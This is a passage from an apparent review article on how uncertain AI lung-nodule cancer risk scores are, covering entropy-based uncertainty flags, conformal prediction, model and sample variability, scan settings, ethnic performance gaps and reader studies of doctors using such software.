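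An invented example shows how this can make the AUC rise and then fall. Suppose the detector missed the tumors of 10 of 100 cancer patients, so their scores are no higher than those of healthy people (an AUC of 0.5), while the other 90 have an AUC of 0.95. The overall AUC is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.905. Referring the most uncertain patients might leave 75 of the 90, now with an AUC of 0.98, and the overall AUC rises to 0.92. Referring many more might leave only 40, with an AUC of 0.99. The 10 missed cancers are then a fifth of those remaining, and the overall AUC falls to 0.89.

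Referral worked much better for nodule detection. Referring fewer than 10% of the candidates greatly improved the results on the rest, and referring more improved them further. The detection network receives an image of every candidate it scores, so a hard case is more likely to produce an intermediate score.

### An uncertainty flag for the Radboud network

Peeters and colleagues tested the Radboud network on selected nodules from a Dutch academic hospital and gave each nodule an uncertainty score. They calculated the entropy of the scores from each of the system's 20 networks and averaged the results. They chose a cut-off of 0.51, which flagged the most uncertain 10% of 883 nodules from the Danish screening trial.

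| | Danish screening trial | Dutch hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules (malignant) | 883 (65) | 374 (207) |
| Share flagged as uncertain | 10% | 27% |
| AUC, all nodules | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| AUC, nodules not flagged | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| AUC, flagged nodules | 0.62 | 0.62 |

In both groups, the network was poor at distinguishing malignant from benign nodules among those flagged. But the flag selects nodules with middling scores, and similar scores make nodules hard to rank. Part of the drop in AUC therefore comes from the selection itself, much as matching nodules by size lowers the AUC.

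The average entropy also captures only the data uncertainty in the entropy split, not disagreement between the 20 networks, although Peeters and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much they vary. If half the networks scored a nodule at 5% and half at 95%, its average entropy would be 0.29, well below the cut-off, and the flag would mark the score as certain. If all 20 gave 50%, the uncertainty would be 1, the maximum. When the networks agree, the flag adds nothing to the risk score, because it marks every score between about 11% and 89% as uncertain.

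Larger nodules and part-solid nodules were flagged more often. Among benign nodules in the Danish trial, the flagged ones averaged 12.3 mm and the others 6.0 mm. The flag marked 62.5% of part-solid nodules of at least 8 mm, 18.1% of solid nodules of that size and 1.9% of solid nodules under 6 mm. Developers can use such patterns to decide which cases to add to the training data.

Peeters and colleagues suggest that the network may have flagged a larger share of the hospital's nodules because it was less certain on unfamiliar scans. But the hospital's benign nodules were also larger, averaging 9.3 mm against 6.5 mm in the Danish trial, and larger benign nodules tend to get middling scores even in screening. A hospital that adopted the cut-off from a screening program would have to plan for nearly three times as many referrals.

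Removing the flagged nodules hardly changed the AUC. In the Danish trial, sensitivity at 95% specificity rose from 68% to just over 80%, but at the hospital only from 32% to 34%. The benefit of such a flag therefore depends mainly on whether doctors judge the referred nodules better than the network does. Peeters and colleagues did not test this and call for a study with readers.

### Entropy peaks at the wrong score

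Entropy is highest at a risk of 50%, but doctors in Britain use a threshold of 10% to decide whether to order a PET-CT. A small error can change the next step for a patient at 10%, while a patient at 50% needs further tests whether the true risk is 40% or 60%.

A 10% threshold implies that missing a cancer is nine times as harmful as a needless work-up. If a needless work-up counts as 1 unit of harm, not working up a nodule with cancer risk p has an expected harm of 9p, and working it up has an expected harm of 1 − p. The smaller of the two is the expected harm of the better choice, and the most that a perfect second opinion could prevent. It is largest at p = 10%, so a second opinion could help most for nodules near the threshold.

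| Risk score | Entropy | Cost that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.10 |

Scores of 10% and 90% have the same entropy, but a perfect second opinion is nine times as valuable at 10% as at 90%. With Peeters and colleagues' cut-off, a nodule that all 20 networks score at 10% would not be flagged as uncertain.

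Disagreement has the same weakness. Two runs at 5% and 15% lead to different next steps, but their disagreement is only 0.02, compared with 0.71 for runs at 5% and 95%. Counting the runs on each side of 10% would give a more useful flag for this decision. With 20 networks, a split of 11 to 9 would mark a nodule for review, while a nodule whose scores all fall between 30% and 70% would go straight to further tests.

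Recent systems still judge a score's uncertainty by how close it is to 50%. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a written description of each nodule in LIDC-IDRI, based on radiologists' ratings of features such as spiculation. If the calibrated score fell within 28 points of 50%, as it did for 23.5% of nodules, the system passed the nodule to a network that analyzes the images. A score of 15% therefore counted as a confident benign result, although a true risk of 15% would lead to a PET-CT in Britain.

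The combined system classified 86.9% of nodules correctly, compared with 85.1% for the image network alone. Islam and colleagues also derived an upper bound on its error rate. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at most the measured rate plus √(ln 20 / 2n), where n is the number of test nodules. Each test had 191 nodules, so the margin is 8.9 percentage points. The measured error rate was 13.1%, which puts the upper bound on the true rate at 22%.

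### Seven networks and four training methods

Tripodi and colleagues tested whether uncertainty estimates could improve the training itself. They compared five convolutional networks and two transformers on LIDC-IDRI and on NoduleMNIST3D, a set of 1,633 low-resolution nodule images that its creators also took from LIDC-IDRI. They trained the networks in four ways:

- The baseline used focal loss, a version of log loss that gives less weight to nodules the network already classifies well.
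- The dropout method measured the uncertainty and accuracy for benign and malignant nodules on the validation data, and gave more weight to the class with high uncertainty and low accuracy.
- The evidential method adjusted the weights in the same way but used the uncertainty from an evidential network.
- The calibration-aware method added an approximation of the expected calibration error (ECE) to the focal loss.

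With only two classes, this reweighting changes only how much a mistake on a cancer counts relative to a mistake on a benign nodule. It does not make the network train harder on individual nodules with uncertain scores. Tripodi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Training with uncertainty reportedly lowered the calibration error by up to 65% on LIDC-IDRI. But temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's logits by a constant, did nearly as well without estimating uncertainty. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on the LIDC-IDRI test nodules.

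| Network | Baseline, unscaled | Baseline, scaled | Dropout, scaled | Evidential, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.087 | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.060 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.118 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.128 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.065 |
| EfficientNet | 0.099 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.201 |
| Swin transformer | 0.072 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.143 |
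| Vision transformer | 0.061 | 0.044 | 0.098 | 0.080 |
| **Average** | **0.104** | **0.061** | **0.079** | **0.093** |

For each of the five convolutional networks, either the dropout or the evidential method had the lowest error, but neither was reliably better than the scaled baseline, which had the lowest error on average. Before scaling, the dropout and evidential methods averaged 0.114 and 0.113, slightly worse than the baseline's 0.104. A developer who picked the best method for each network after looking at the test results would overestimate the gain.

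The test set is also too small to rank the methods. It holds 15% of the 809 filtered nodules, or about 121, so a single nodule changes the accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The ECE is especially noisy because it splits these nodules into bins. A perfectly calibrated network that scored 40 nodules near 3%, 40 near 97%, and the other 41 across the eight bins in between would still have an average ECE of roughly 0.07 by chance. Many of the differences in the table are therefore no larger than the noise.

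Tripodi and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty identifies errors. They calculated the probability that a misclassified nodule has a higher uncertainty than a correctly classified one, which would be 0.5 by chance. Averaged over the seven networks, the baseline did best on NoduleMNIST3D, at 0.697. Calibration-aware training did best on LIDC-IDRI, at 0.696, but reached only 0.581 on NoduleMNIST3D. Dropout did poorly on both.

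At a value of 0.70, most errors go undetected. With an accuracy of 83%, a network misclassifies about 20 of the 121 nodules. If the uncertainty values follow bell curves, referring the 24 most uncertain nodules would catch about 8 of those errors and miss 12, while referring 24 at random would catch about 4. With only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for one network's 0.70 runs from about 0.56 to 0.84. Averaging over seven networks reduces this uncertainty only partly because they all score the same nodules.

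Because Tripodi and colleagues filtered out nodules with intermediate ratings, the test set also contains few cases where data uncertainty should be high. A flag that works poorly on this set might work better or worse on the full range of nodules.

Evidential training failed outright in one case, the vision transformer on NoduleMNIST3D. The model's AUC fell to 0.50, or chance, compared with 0.83 for the baseline. Its accuracy was still 79%, because about 75% of the nodules in that set are benign, and its ECE of 0.08 did not reveal the failure. Tripodi and colleagues suspect that evidential training works poorly for transformers on low-resolution images, but they say the cause remains poorly understood.

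### Sets of diagnoses with a guarantee

Conformal prediction takes a different approach and outputs a set of possible diagnoses. The set contains one diagnosis when the network's score is clear and both when it is not. The procedure needs n calibration nodules with known outcomes that played no part in training:

1. For each calibration nodule, subtract the probability the network gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. A high result means that the network was badly wrong.
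2. Sort the results and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off q. Here α is the error rate the developers accept.
3. For a new nodule, keep every diagnosis for which 1 minus its probability is at most q.

With 99 calibration nodules and an α of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest result. Suppose it is 0.70. A nodule that scores 20% has a result of 0.20 for benign and 0.80 for malignant, so its set contains only "benign". A nodule that scores 40% has results of 0.60 and 0.40, so its set contains both diagnoses, and a doctor has to decide. If the cut-off is below 0.5, a nodule that scores near 50% gets an empty set. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of advanced lung cancer, treats an empty set as containing both answers. It allows an error rate of 20%, because a stricter target would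 have left many more patients with both answers.

The set contains the correct diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α, however bad the network is. A worse network produces more sets that contain both diagnoses. This guarantee assumes that the calibration nodules and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same population.

An overall guarantee means little when cancer is rare. If 1.1% of nodules are malignant, a system that always outputs "benign" is right 98.9% of the time and misses every cancer. An overall figure can also hide differences between classes when the proportions are less extreme. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports that, in a test on chest X-rays, prediction sets contained the right answer 90% of the time overall, but 84% of the time for one class and 92% for the other.

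The remedy is to calibrate each diagnosis separately, as *Radiomics-Based Thyroid Nodule Classification with Label-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2026) does for thyroid nodules. This guarantees that at least 1 − α of malignant nodules get a prediction set that includes "malignant", and at least 1 − α of benign nodules get one that includes "benign". The guarantee for cancers then depends only on the cancers in the calibration set, which are few.

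Small calibration sets weaken the guarantee in practice. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the guaranteed rate is an average over many possible calibration sets, while a hospital usually calibrates once. In their test on images of colon tissue, with a target of 90%, 19% of calibrations on ten cases gave sets that contained the right answer less than 85% of the time. The problem disappeared only with 200 cases. Calibrating on 49 cancers, the number in Dinnessen and colleagues' hospital test, would give a true rate anywhere from about 80% to 97%.

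Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, applied a related method to lung nodules, though to finding them and not to judging whether they are cancer. They wanted a detector to miss at most 10% of the nodules in a scan, on average. The method picks the highest confidence threshold for which:

(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.10

Here R is the average share of nodules missed in n calibration scans. With 49 scans, the rule allows R to be at most 8.2%, which leaves a margin for the small sample.

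The number of false alarms that came with this guarantee depended on how strictly the researchers defined a nodule. When they counted only nodules marked by at least three of four radiologists, the detector found 91% of them with 2.25 false alarms per scan. When a mark from one radiologist was enough, it again found 91%, but with 118 false alarms per scan, far too many for a radiologist to check. On that broader set, a fixed threshold of 0.5 produced 1.7 false alarms per scan but found only 71% of the nodules.

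Hulsman and colleagues warn that the guarantee breaks down when new scans differ from the calibration scans. For cancer scores, separate cut-offs for benign and malignant nodules would still work if only the base rate changed, because each cut-off depends only on nodules with the same diagnosis. They would not withstand a change in how the nodules look. If more of a hospital's large benign nodules are infections that resemble tumors, a cut-off calibrated on screening scans would label too many of them "malignant" without including "benign" as a possibility.

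## How certain can one patient's risk be?

Calibration curves and prediction sets describe how scores perform across a group of nodules, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. Two models can both perform well across the group and still estimate very different risks for that patient. Dinnessen and colleagues show four examples from their hospital.

| Patient | Diagnosis | Radboud network | Brock model |
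|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 64, three other nodules | cancer | 65% | 5% |
| Man, 61, no other nodules | benign | 3% | 16% |
| Woman, 45, one other nodule | benign | 0.3% | 10% |
| Woman, 81 | benign | 17% | 21% |

For both men, the two scores fall on opposite sides of the 10% threshold that British doctors use. A doctor who followed the Brock model would have ordered further tests for the harmless nodule but not for the cancer. Poor calibration does not explain the disagreement, because correcting the network's scores for the low base rate in Dutch hospitals would turn 65% into about 19% and 3% into 0.4%, which are still on the opposite side of the threshold from the Brock scores.

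The Brock score correlated much more strongly with nodule size in this study (0.88) than the network's score did (0.52). The researchers picked these four nodules as illustrations, so they do not show which model is right more often when the two disagree.

### The reference class problem

*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that no one has a single true risk. Each person belongs to many groups, and the cancer rate depends on which group the model uses, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

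In the Beijing screening study of nodule counts, 3.2% of people with two nodules had cancer. Among those whose largest nodule was medium-sized, the rate was 4.9%. Someone in the second group is also in the first, and both rates are correct. Taking the person's age or smoking history into account would give further rates.

Calibration does not settle which group of nodules a patient's risk should be based on. Suppose a model gives 200 nodules a score of 10% and 20 of them are cancer, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Of these nodules, 100 are spiculated, with 13 cancers, and 100 are smooth, with 7. If the model ignores the nodule's edge, its score is right for the 200 nodules together but too low for the spiculated ones and too high for the smooth ones. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, consider calibration in smaller and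 smaller groups very difficult to achieve without enormous datasets.

Each nodule is already either cancerous or benign, so dividing nodules into finer and finer groups would eventually separate the two kinds completely. A score between 0 and 100% reflects the data uncertainty that remains given the available facts.

### The sample behind the model

Even when a patient's inputs stay the same, the risk score depends on which patients happened to be in the training data. Researchers can measure this by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from the training patients, so that some appear several times and others not at all. They rebuild the model by the same method and score the same patient again. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how much that patient's score varies.

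Riley and his colleagues did this with 40,830 heart attack patients, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. Their model used eight inputs to estimate the risk of death. For a patient with an estimated risk of 20%, the rebuilt models gave risks between about 15% and 25%. When the researchers kept only 500 patients, 35 of whom had died, that range widened to about 0 to 80%. Some patients with an estimated risk of 20% had a 15–20% chance of falling below a 10% threshold in another version of the model.

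The AUC did not reveal this. It was 0.82 for the model built on 500 patients and 0.80 for the one built on all of them. Among the rebuilt versions of the 500-patient model, 95% had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.82. The AUC averages over all pairs of patients, so large errors for individuals can cancel out.

The large dataset contained about 356 deaths per input and the small one about 4. The Brock model was fitted to roughly 100 cancers and has ten coefficients besides its constant, or about ten cancers per coefficient. That is above the minimum of about 7 that Riley and colleagues calculate for their heart attack model, but the minimum varies from one problem to another. When researchers refitted the Brock model at MD Anderson, they had only about four cancers per coefficient, as few as the unstable heart attack model had deaths per input.

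This ratio is of little use for neural networks, which have far more weights than training cases. Averaging models built on resampled data reduces the variation, as *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) explains. The Radboud score already averages 20 networks, but they all learned from the same screening trial, so the score still depends on who took part in it.

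### The choice of model

Training on more patients cannot remove the differences in estimated risk that come from developers' choices. To compare the effects of these choices and of sample size, Barreñada and colleagues used different models to estimate the same 100 patients' risk that their ovarian tumor was malignant. They tried all 594 combinations of 33 ways of building the model, 6 ways of defining the measurements and filling in missing values, and training data from 3 hospitals. They trained each combination on 100 random samples, which gave 59,400 models at each sample size.

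For each patient, the researchers calculated the range containing the middle 95% of the risk estimates. They also calculated the share of models that disagreed with the majority about whether the risk was at least 10%, a common threshold for ovarian tumors.

| What varied | Training patients | Average range for one patient | Models that disagreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample only | 400 | 22 points | 6% |
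| Random sample only | 10,000 | 4 points | 1% |
| Sample, model, data and hospital | 400 | 46 points | 12% |
| Sample, model, data and hospital | 10,000 | 39 points | 11% |

With 10,000 training patients, the random sample hardly affected a typical patient's estimated risk any more, but the other choices still changed it by 39 percentage points. One patient's estimates covered almost the whole scale. The average AUC was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row.

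These ranges would probably be narrower for lung nodules in ordinary practice, where cancer is rarer than the 37% found among the ovarian tumors and risks therefore vary less. Some of the 59,400 models were also so poor that doctors would have done better without them, and including them widened the ranges. On the other hand, every model used the same six inputs, while the Brock model and the Radboud network share almost no inputs, so their estimates could differ more.

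Studies in other fields support this. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* examined heart disease risk in English primary care and estimated that the choice of model could lead to 3.8 million people in England being wrongly classified as needing statins. Standard measures of population-level performance did not reveal the problem.

AJMC's *Lung Cancer Risk Models Are Multiplying Faster Than They Can Be Validated* (2026) describes a review that found 91 new models for screening and nodules, few of which had been calibrated or tested on outside data. In *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* (2025), Zhuang, Tabatabaei and colleagues compared their own network with others on individual patients. Their network gave two cancers scores of 31% and 44%, while the other models scored them close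 to zero. It also gave a benign nodule 82%, while another system correctly rated that patient as low risk.

### The settings of the scan

Software turns a scanner's raw measurements into an image, and the result depends on settings such as the slice thickness and the reconstruction kernel, a filter that makes the image smoother or sharper. Sharp kernels show edges more clearly but add grain.

*Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) compared the same scans reconstructed with soft and sharp kernels. Changing the kernel altered the software's diameter measurements by 0.27 mm on average and moved 8 of 155 nodules across one of the Fleischner Society's size limits of 6 and 8 mm. In a larger set, 12% of nodules between 6 and 10 mm crossed a limit (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%), and none above 10 mm did.

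A shift of this size can change a Brock-based decision. The invented 68-year-old woman's risk would be 9.6% if her nodule measured 8.7 mm and 10.5% if it measured 9.0 mm. *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* found that the kernel can also affect whether software classifies a nodule as solid or part-solid, but found no such effect for slice thickness. Reclassifying the woman's original 12 mm nodule as part-solid would raise her risk from 20% to 27%.

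Slice thickness strongly affects models that use radiomic features, which are calculated measures of a nodule's shape and texture. *Deep learning–based CT slice synthesis improves radiomic feature reproducibility and discriminative performance* compared 1 mm and 5 mm slices from 506 patients. Fewer than 1% of the features had nearly the same values at both thicknesses. Software that creates thin slices from thick ones raised this share to about 27%.

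Two studies of Sybil, the whole-scan model, seem to disagree about these settings. *Exploring the impact of acquisition and reconstruction parameters* (2024) reconstructed the raw data from each of 169 low-dose scans in six ways, using three kernels and two slice thicknesses. Sybil's risk scores varied with both kernel and thickness. In *Significance of Image Reconstruction Parameters for Future Lung Cancer Risk Prediction*, Simon, Mikhael and colleagues compared Sybil's AUC on matched pairs of scans and found it almost unchanged. For example, the AUC for cancers within a year was 0.98 on 2 mm slices and 0.99 on 5 mm slices. The difference was significant only between the best and worst combinations of settings, for risks two to four years ahead.

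Both results can be true. If a sharper kernel raised every score by a third, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a patient at 8% would move to almost 11%. Simon's comparison of standard and bone filters was also imprecise, with an AUC confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99 on the standard images.

Injected contrast is harder to study because researchers usually need two scans of the same person. The available evidence compares groups, so it doesn't show how far contrast moves one patient's score. On 70 patients with diagnostic scans, some of them with contrast, Zhuang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.66 for Sybil and 0.68 for the Radboud network. They attribute the low AUCs to the networks being trained only on low-dose screening scans. But the nodules were also hard for radiologists, six of whom had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.85 on cases from the same collection. At MD Anderson,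 contrast explained little of Sybil's poor result.

### Facts the model lacks

The Radboud network receives a 5 cm block of the scan and no patient history, so it would give the same score to two people with identical nodules even if one had smoked 50 pack-years more than the other. Winter and colleagues estimated that every 25 pack-years multiply the odds of cancer by about 1.5, so the heavier smoker's odds would be about 2.25 times the lighter smoker's. If the lighter smoker's risk is 7%, the heavier smoker's is about 14%.

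A scan can supply some of the missing facts. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* notes that Sybil's developers could use the model to identify a person's sex, height, weight and smoking status from the scan alone. The small block of the scan that the Radboud network uses contains much less of this information.

### Differences between ethnic groups

A score can also be systematically wrong for a group that was rare in the training data. *Performance of Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Models* (Feng, Guida and colleagues, June 2026) tested 16 models on 641,830 Americans aged 50 to 80 who had smoked. Of these people, 585,787 were White, 39,872 Black, 9,781 Hispanic and 6,390 Asian. The models are for deciding whom to screen, not for assessing nodules.

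Eleven of the 16 models predicted fewer than 75 cancers among Black participants for every 100 that occurred. A model that predicts 75 for every 100 would give someone with a 2% risk a score of 1.5%, just under the 1.51% cut-off of the Manchester screening program. The models also ranked people less accurately in some groups: 15 of the 16 had a lower AUC for Black than for White participants, and 13 had their lowest AUC for Asian participants. IARC led the study, and its summary, *Performance of lung cancer risk prediction models* (2026), reports that the models were built mainly on data from White people. One exception was ALARM, a model from a Chinese population, which ranked Asian participants better than any Western model did, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

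Still, when each model selected as many people as the current US screening criteria do, all of them found more cancers per person screened on average than the criteria did, and efficiency differed less between groups. No model or set of criteria did best on every measure while also narrowing the gaps between groups.

*Fairness Evaluation* looked for similar gaps in models that read scans. It used 5,911 scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, 93% of them from White participants. At 90% specificity, the Radboud network caught 69% of cancers in White participants (65% to 73%) and 39% in Black participants (23% to 59%). Recorded clinical risk factors did not explain the gap. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because the figure for Black participants comes from only 28 scans with cancer. Sybil's AUC was 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men.

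Earlier American tests of Sybil used groups that were more than 90% White, according to the lung cancer news site ILCN. A newer test in Chicago, also reported by ILCN, included 2,092 people, 62% of them Black. Only 68 of the 2,092 had cancer, so this test too allows only a rough comparison between groups.

### An interval around 10%

Suppose a hospital has followed 100 nodules that closely resemble a new patient's, and 10 of them were cancer. The observed rate is 10%, but another 100 nodules of the same kind might contain 6 cancers or 15. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate:

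(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.10, n is 100 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 5.5% to 17%. A British doctor would order a repeat scan for a risk at the lower end and a PET-CT for one at the upper end.

| Similar nodules | Cancers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2–40% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5–17% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8–12% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.4–10.6% |

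The hospital could narrow the interval by using a looser definition of "similar" and counting more nodules, but the rate would then describe the patient less well. The interval also accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for the choice of model, the scan settings or any difference between the hospital's earlier patients and the new one.

A small error in estimated risk does little harm near the 10% work-up threshold. That threshold implies that a missed cancer is as harmful as nine needless work-ups. If the true risk is 17%, skipping the work-up has an expected harm of 9 × 0.17 = 1.53 needless work-ups, compared with 0.83 for doing it, so the wrong choice adds harm equal to 0.7 of a needless work-up. If the true risk is 5.5%, doing the work-up adds about 0.45 compared with waiting. The potential harm was much greater for the 64-year-old man. If the network's 65% was right,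 skipping the work-up because of the Brock score would add harm equal to 5.5 needless work-ups. Disagreement between models can therefore matter far more than the sampling error that an interval measures.

### Showing the interval to doctors and patients

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that models should report an interval with every risk. In their example, a model built on 500 heart attack patients gave one person a risk of 24% with an interval of about 8% to 58%, which is too wide to guide treatment. Without the interval, a doctor would not know that this 24% is less reliable than the same figure from a larger study. Wide intervals can also be a sign that a model was built with little data on a particular group. They cite a study of chemotherapy patients in which the intervals were wider for Black patients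 than for others.

Patient groups told the researchers that they generally wanted to know the uncertainty. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a doctor giving a 70% chance of survival and wondered how reliable that figure was. The same person acknowledged that some patients would rather not know, particularly if only one treatment is available.

Opponents reply that the risk already expresses uncertainty. "Ten of 100 people like you have cancer" leaves open whether the patient is one of the ten, and adding a range around the ten may only confuse patients. International standards for patient decision aids urge caution about such ranges because people may find the extra uncertainty distressing and hard to understand.

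The width of the interval may also make no difference to the decision. The expected benefit of a work-up rises linearly with the risk, so only the average of the possible risks matters. Two patients with an estimated risk of 12% should get the same next step if they have to decide now, even if one has an interval of 11% to 13% and the other has an interval of 4% to 30%.

Riley and colleagues give two reasons to look beyond the single risk that a model reports. First, the average of the possible risks can differ from that figure. In their prostate cancer example, the model gave a man a risk of 5.1%, just above his own 5% threshold for a biopsy, but the average over the rebuilt models was 4.7%, below it. Second, the interval helps to decide whether to gather more information before acting. For a lung nodule, that could mean a second model's score or an earlier scan from another hospital.

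Two patients with the same interval can make different choices. Riley and his colleagues describe a 0.5% risk of prostate cancer with an interval of 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might decline a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might ask for more tests because the risk could be as high as 10%. Riley and his colleagues want every model to make its uncertainty available, but they advise against presenting it to every patient by default. They base their case for sharing it with patients on conversations rather than an experiment, and they call for research into how to explain it.

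## Do the scores improve doctors' decisions?

Doctors can ignore a correct score or follow a wrong one, so an accurate network does not guarantee better decisions. Researchers test this with reader studies, in which doctors judge old scans with known outcomes, once with the software and once without. Many studies leave a washout period of at least four weeks between the two readings so that the doctors forget the cases.

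### Reading with and without a score

In *Artificial intelligence tool for assessment of indeterminate pulmonary nodules detected with CT* (2022), Kim, Oke and colleagues asked six radiologists and six pulmonologists to judge 300 nodules with and without the score from Optellum's network. With the score, the doctors' average AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.89. Their sensitivity rose from 94.1% to 97.9% at the 5% risk threshold, and from 52.6% to 63.1% at the 65% threshold. This means they rated about ten more of every 100 cancers above 65%, the range where US practice favors surgery.

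Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, reviewed 17 reader studies of AI assistance published between 2017 and 2022. Only four dealt with telling malignant from benign nodules. Three of the four reported AUCs, which rose by 0.02 to 0.07 with AI. Ewals and colleagues judged all 17 studies to have a high risk of bias, often because the researchers had excluded patients with lung disease.

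Three newer studies tested products that regulators have since approved or cleared. Zhu and colleagues tested DeepFAN with 12 radiologists who had one to five years of experience. Median Technologies funded the RELIVE study of its product eyonis LCS, which Voyton, Siot and colleagues report in *AI-Assistance Improving Lung Nodule Risk Assessment in Lung Cancer Screening*. The software consultancy Innolitics summarizes a study of RevealAI-Lung, from the US company RevealDx.

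| Study | Readers | Cases | AUC without software | AUC with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 12 radiologists and pulmonologists | 300 nodules | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| DeepFAN | 12 junior radiologists | 463 nodules, 52% malignant | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| RELIVE | 16 US board-certified radiologists | 480 screening patients, 33% with cancer | 0.828 | 0.843 |
| RevealAI-Lung | 10 radiologists | 108 patients with incidental nodules | 0.54 | 0.72 |

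The software helped doctors most where they did worst without it. The RevealAI-Lung study used benign and malignant nodules of similar size, so the radiologists did little better than chance on their own. The radiologists in RELIVE did well without the software, and their AUC rose by only 0.015 with it. RELIVE radiologists with two to six years of experience gained the most.

The software also made doctors more consistent with one another. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if readers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa rose from 0.313 to 0.421 with DeepFAN, which is still only moderate agreement. The readers also rated each nodule from 1 (benign) to 10 (malignant), and these ratings became more reliable. Of the nodules they rated 10, 85% were cancer when they worked without DeepFAN and 97% when they worked with it.

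### Why doctors did worse than the software

On the trial's nodules, DeepFAN alone had an AUC of 0.954, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%. Doctors using it did worse on average than they would have by copying its answers, with an AUC of 0.78, a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 73%.

With DeepFAN, doctors corrected some of their mistakes but also made new ones. Without it, they called 40% of benign nodules malignant and 31% of malignant nodules benign. With it, they corrected 43% and 41% of these errors, respectively. Those corrections alone would have lowered the error rates to about 23% and 18%, but the actual rates were 27% and 23%. So in roughly four or five of every 100 readings, doctors were right without DeepFAN but wrong with it.

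DeepFAN's mistakes can hardly explain all these reversals, because it misjudged only 5% of the malignant nodules. Doctors also sometimes judge the same scan differently on a second reading, and the software's measured effect in a reader study includes these changes.

Reader 12, a radiologist, had the highest unaided AUC of the group. With DeepFAN, this reader corrected 21% of the original errors but made about as many new ones, so accuracy stayed at 73%. Reader 2 started with more errors but corrected 68% of them, raising accuracy from 66% to 88%.

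The doctors gained less on the hardest nodules than on those of medium difficulty. Zhu and colleagues called a nodule highly difficult if fewer than a third of the unaided readers classified it correctly. On these nodules, DeepFAN's AUC was 0.64, and the doctors' rose from 0.11 to 0.23 with its help. An AUC far below 0.5 means the doctors usually ranked the benign nodules as more suspicious than the cancers, which is expected because this group contains only nodules that most unaided readers misclassified. According to Zhu and colleagues, benign nodules that look malignant often lead doctors to reject a correct suggestion.

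### Openness and over-reliance

Santos, Santos and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the influence of human factors towards a new AI-CADe/x system*, studied whether doctors' attitudes affect how much they gain from the software. Twelve radiologists judged 240 cases, 95 of them cancer, and answered a survey. On a five-point scale, their median trust in the software was 4 for finding nodules and 3 for estimating the nodules' cancer risk.

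Five of the radiologists considered the software's suggestion even when it contradicted their first impression. Their performance improved by 6.25%, compared with 3.02% for the other seven. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the comparison included only 12 radiologists, and the interval for the first group ran from −1.95% to 8.35%. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether attitudes to AI, personality or experience explained why doctors performed worse than DeepFAN, and found that none did.

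Being open to the software's advice helps doctors only if the software is usually right. DeepFAN classified about 90% of the trial's nodules correctly, so a doctor who deferred to it more often would have done better. In a hospital where the software is less accurate, deferring to it more often would add errors.

Zhu and colleagues found that doctors' accuracy depended heavily on DeepFAN's. After adjusting for the nodule's difficulty and the reader's education, they estimated that the odds of a correct reading were about 5.6 times as high when DeepFAN was right as when it was wrong (a coefficient of 1.72, and e^1.72 ≈ 5.6).

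That figure does not prove that doctors relied too much on the software, because some nodules may be hard for both the network and the doctor to judge, and adjusting for three levels of difficulty may not fully account for this. A better test would give doctors deliberately wrong scores for some nodules and compare their answers with those of doctors who received correct scores or none. The DeepFAN trial used only the software's real outputs, so it can't distinguish doctors whom the software misled from doctors who would have made the same mistake without it.

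### What reader studies leave out

Radiologists in a reader study do not send anyone to surgery by calling a harmless nodule malignant, and they do not have to explain a missed cancer to a patient. In the clinic, either pressure could change how much weight a doctor gives to the score.

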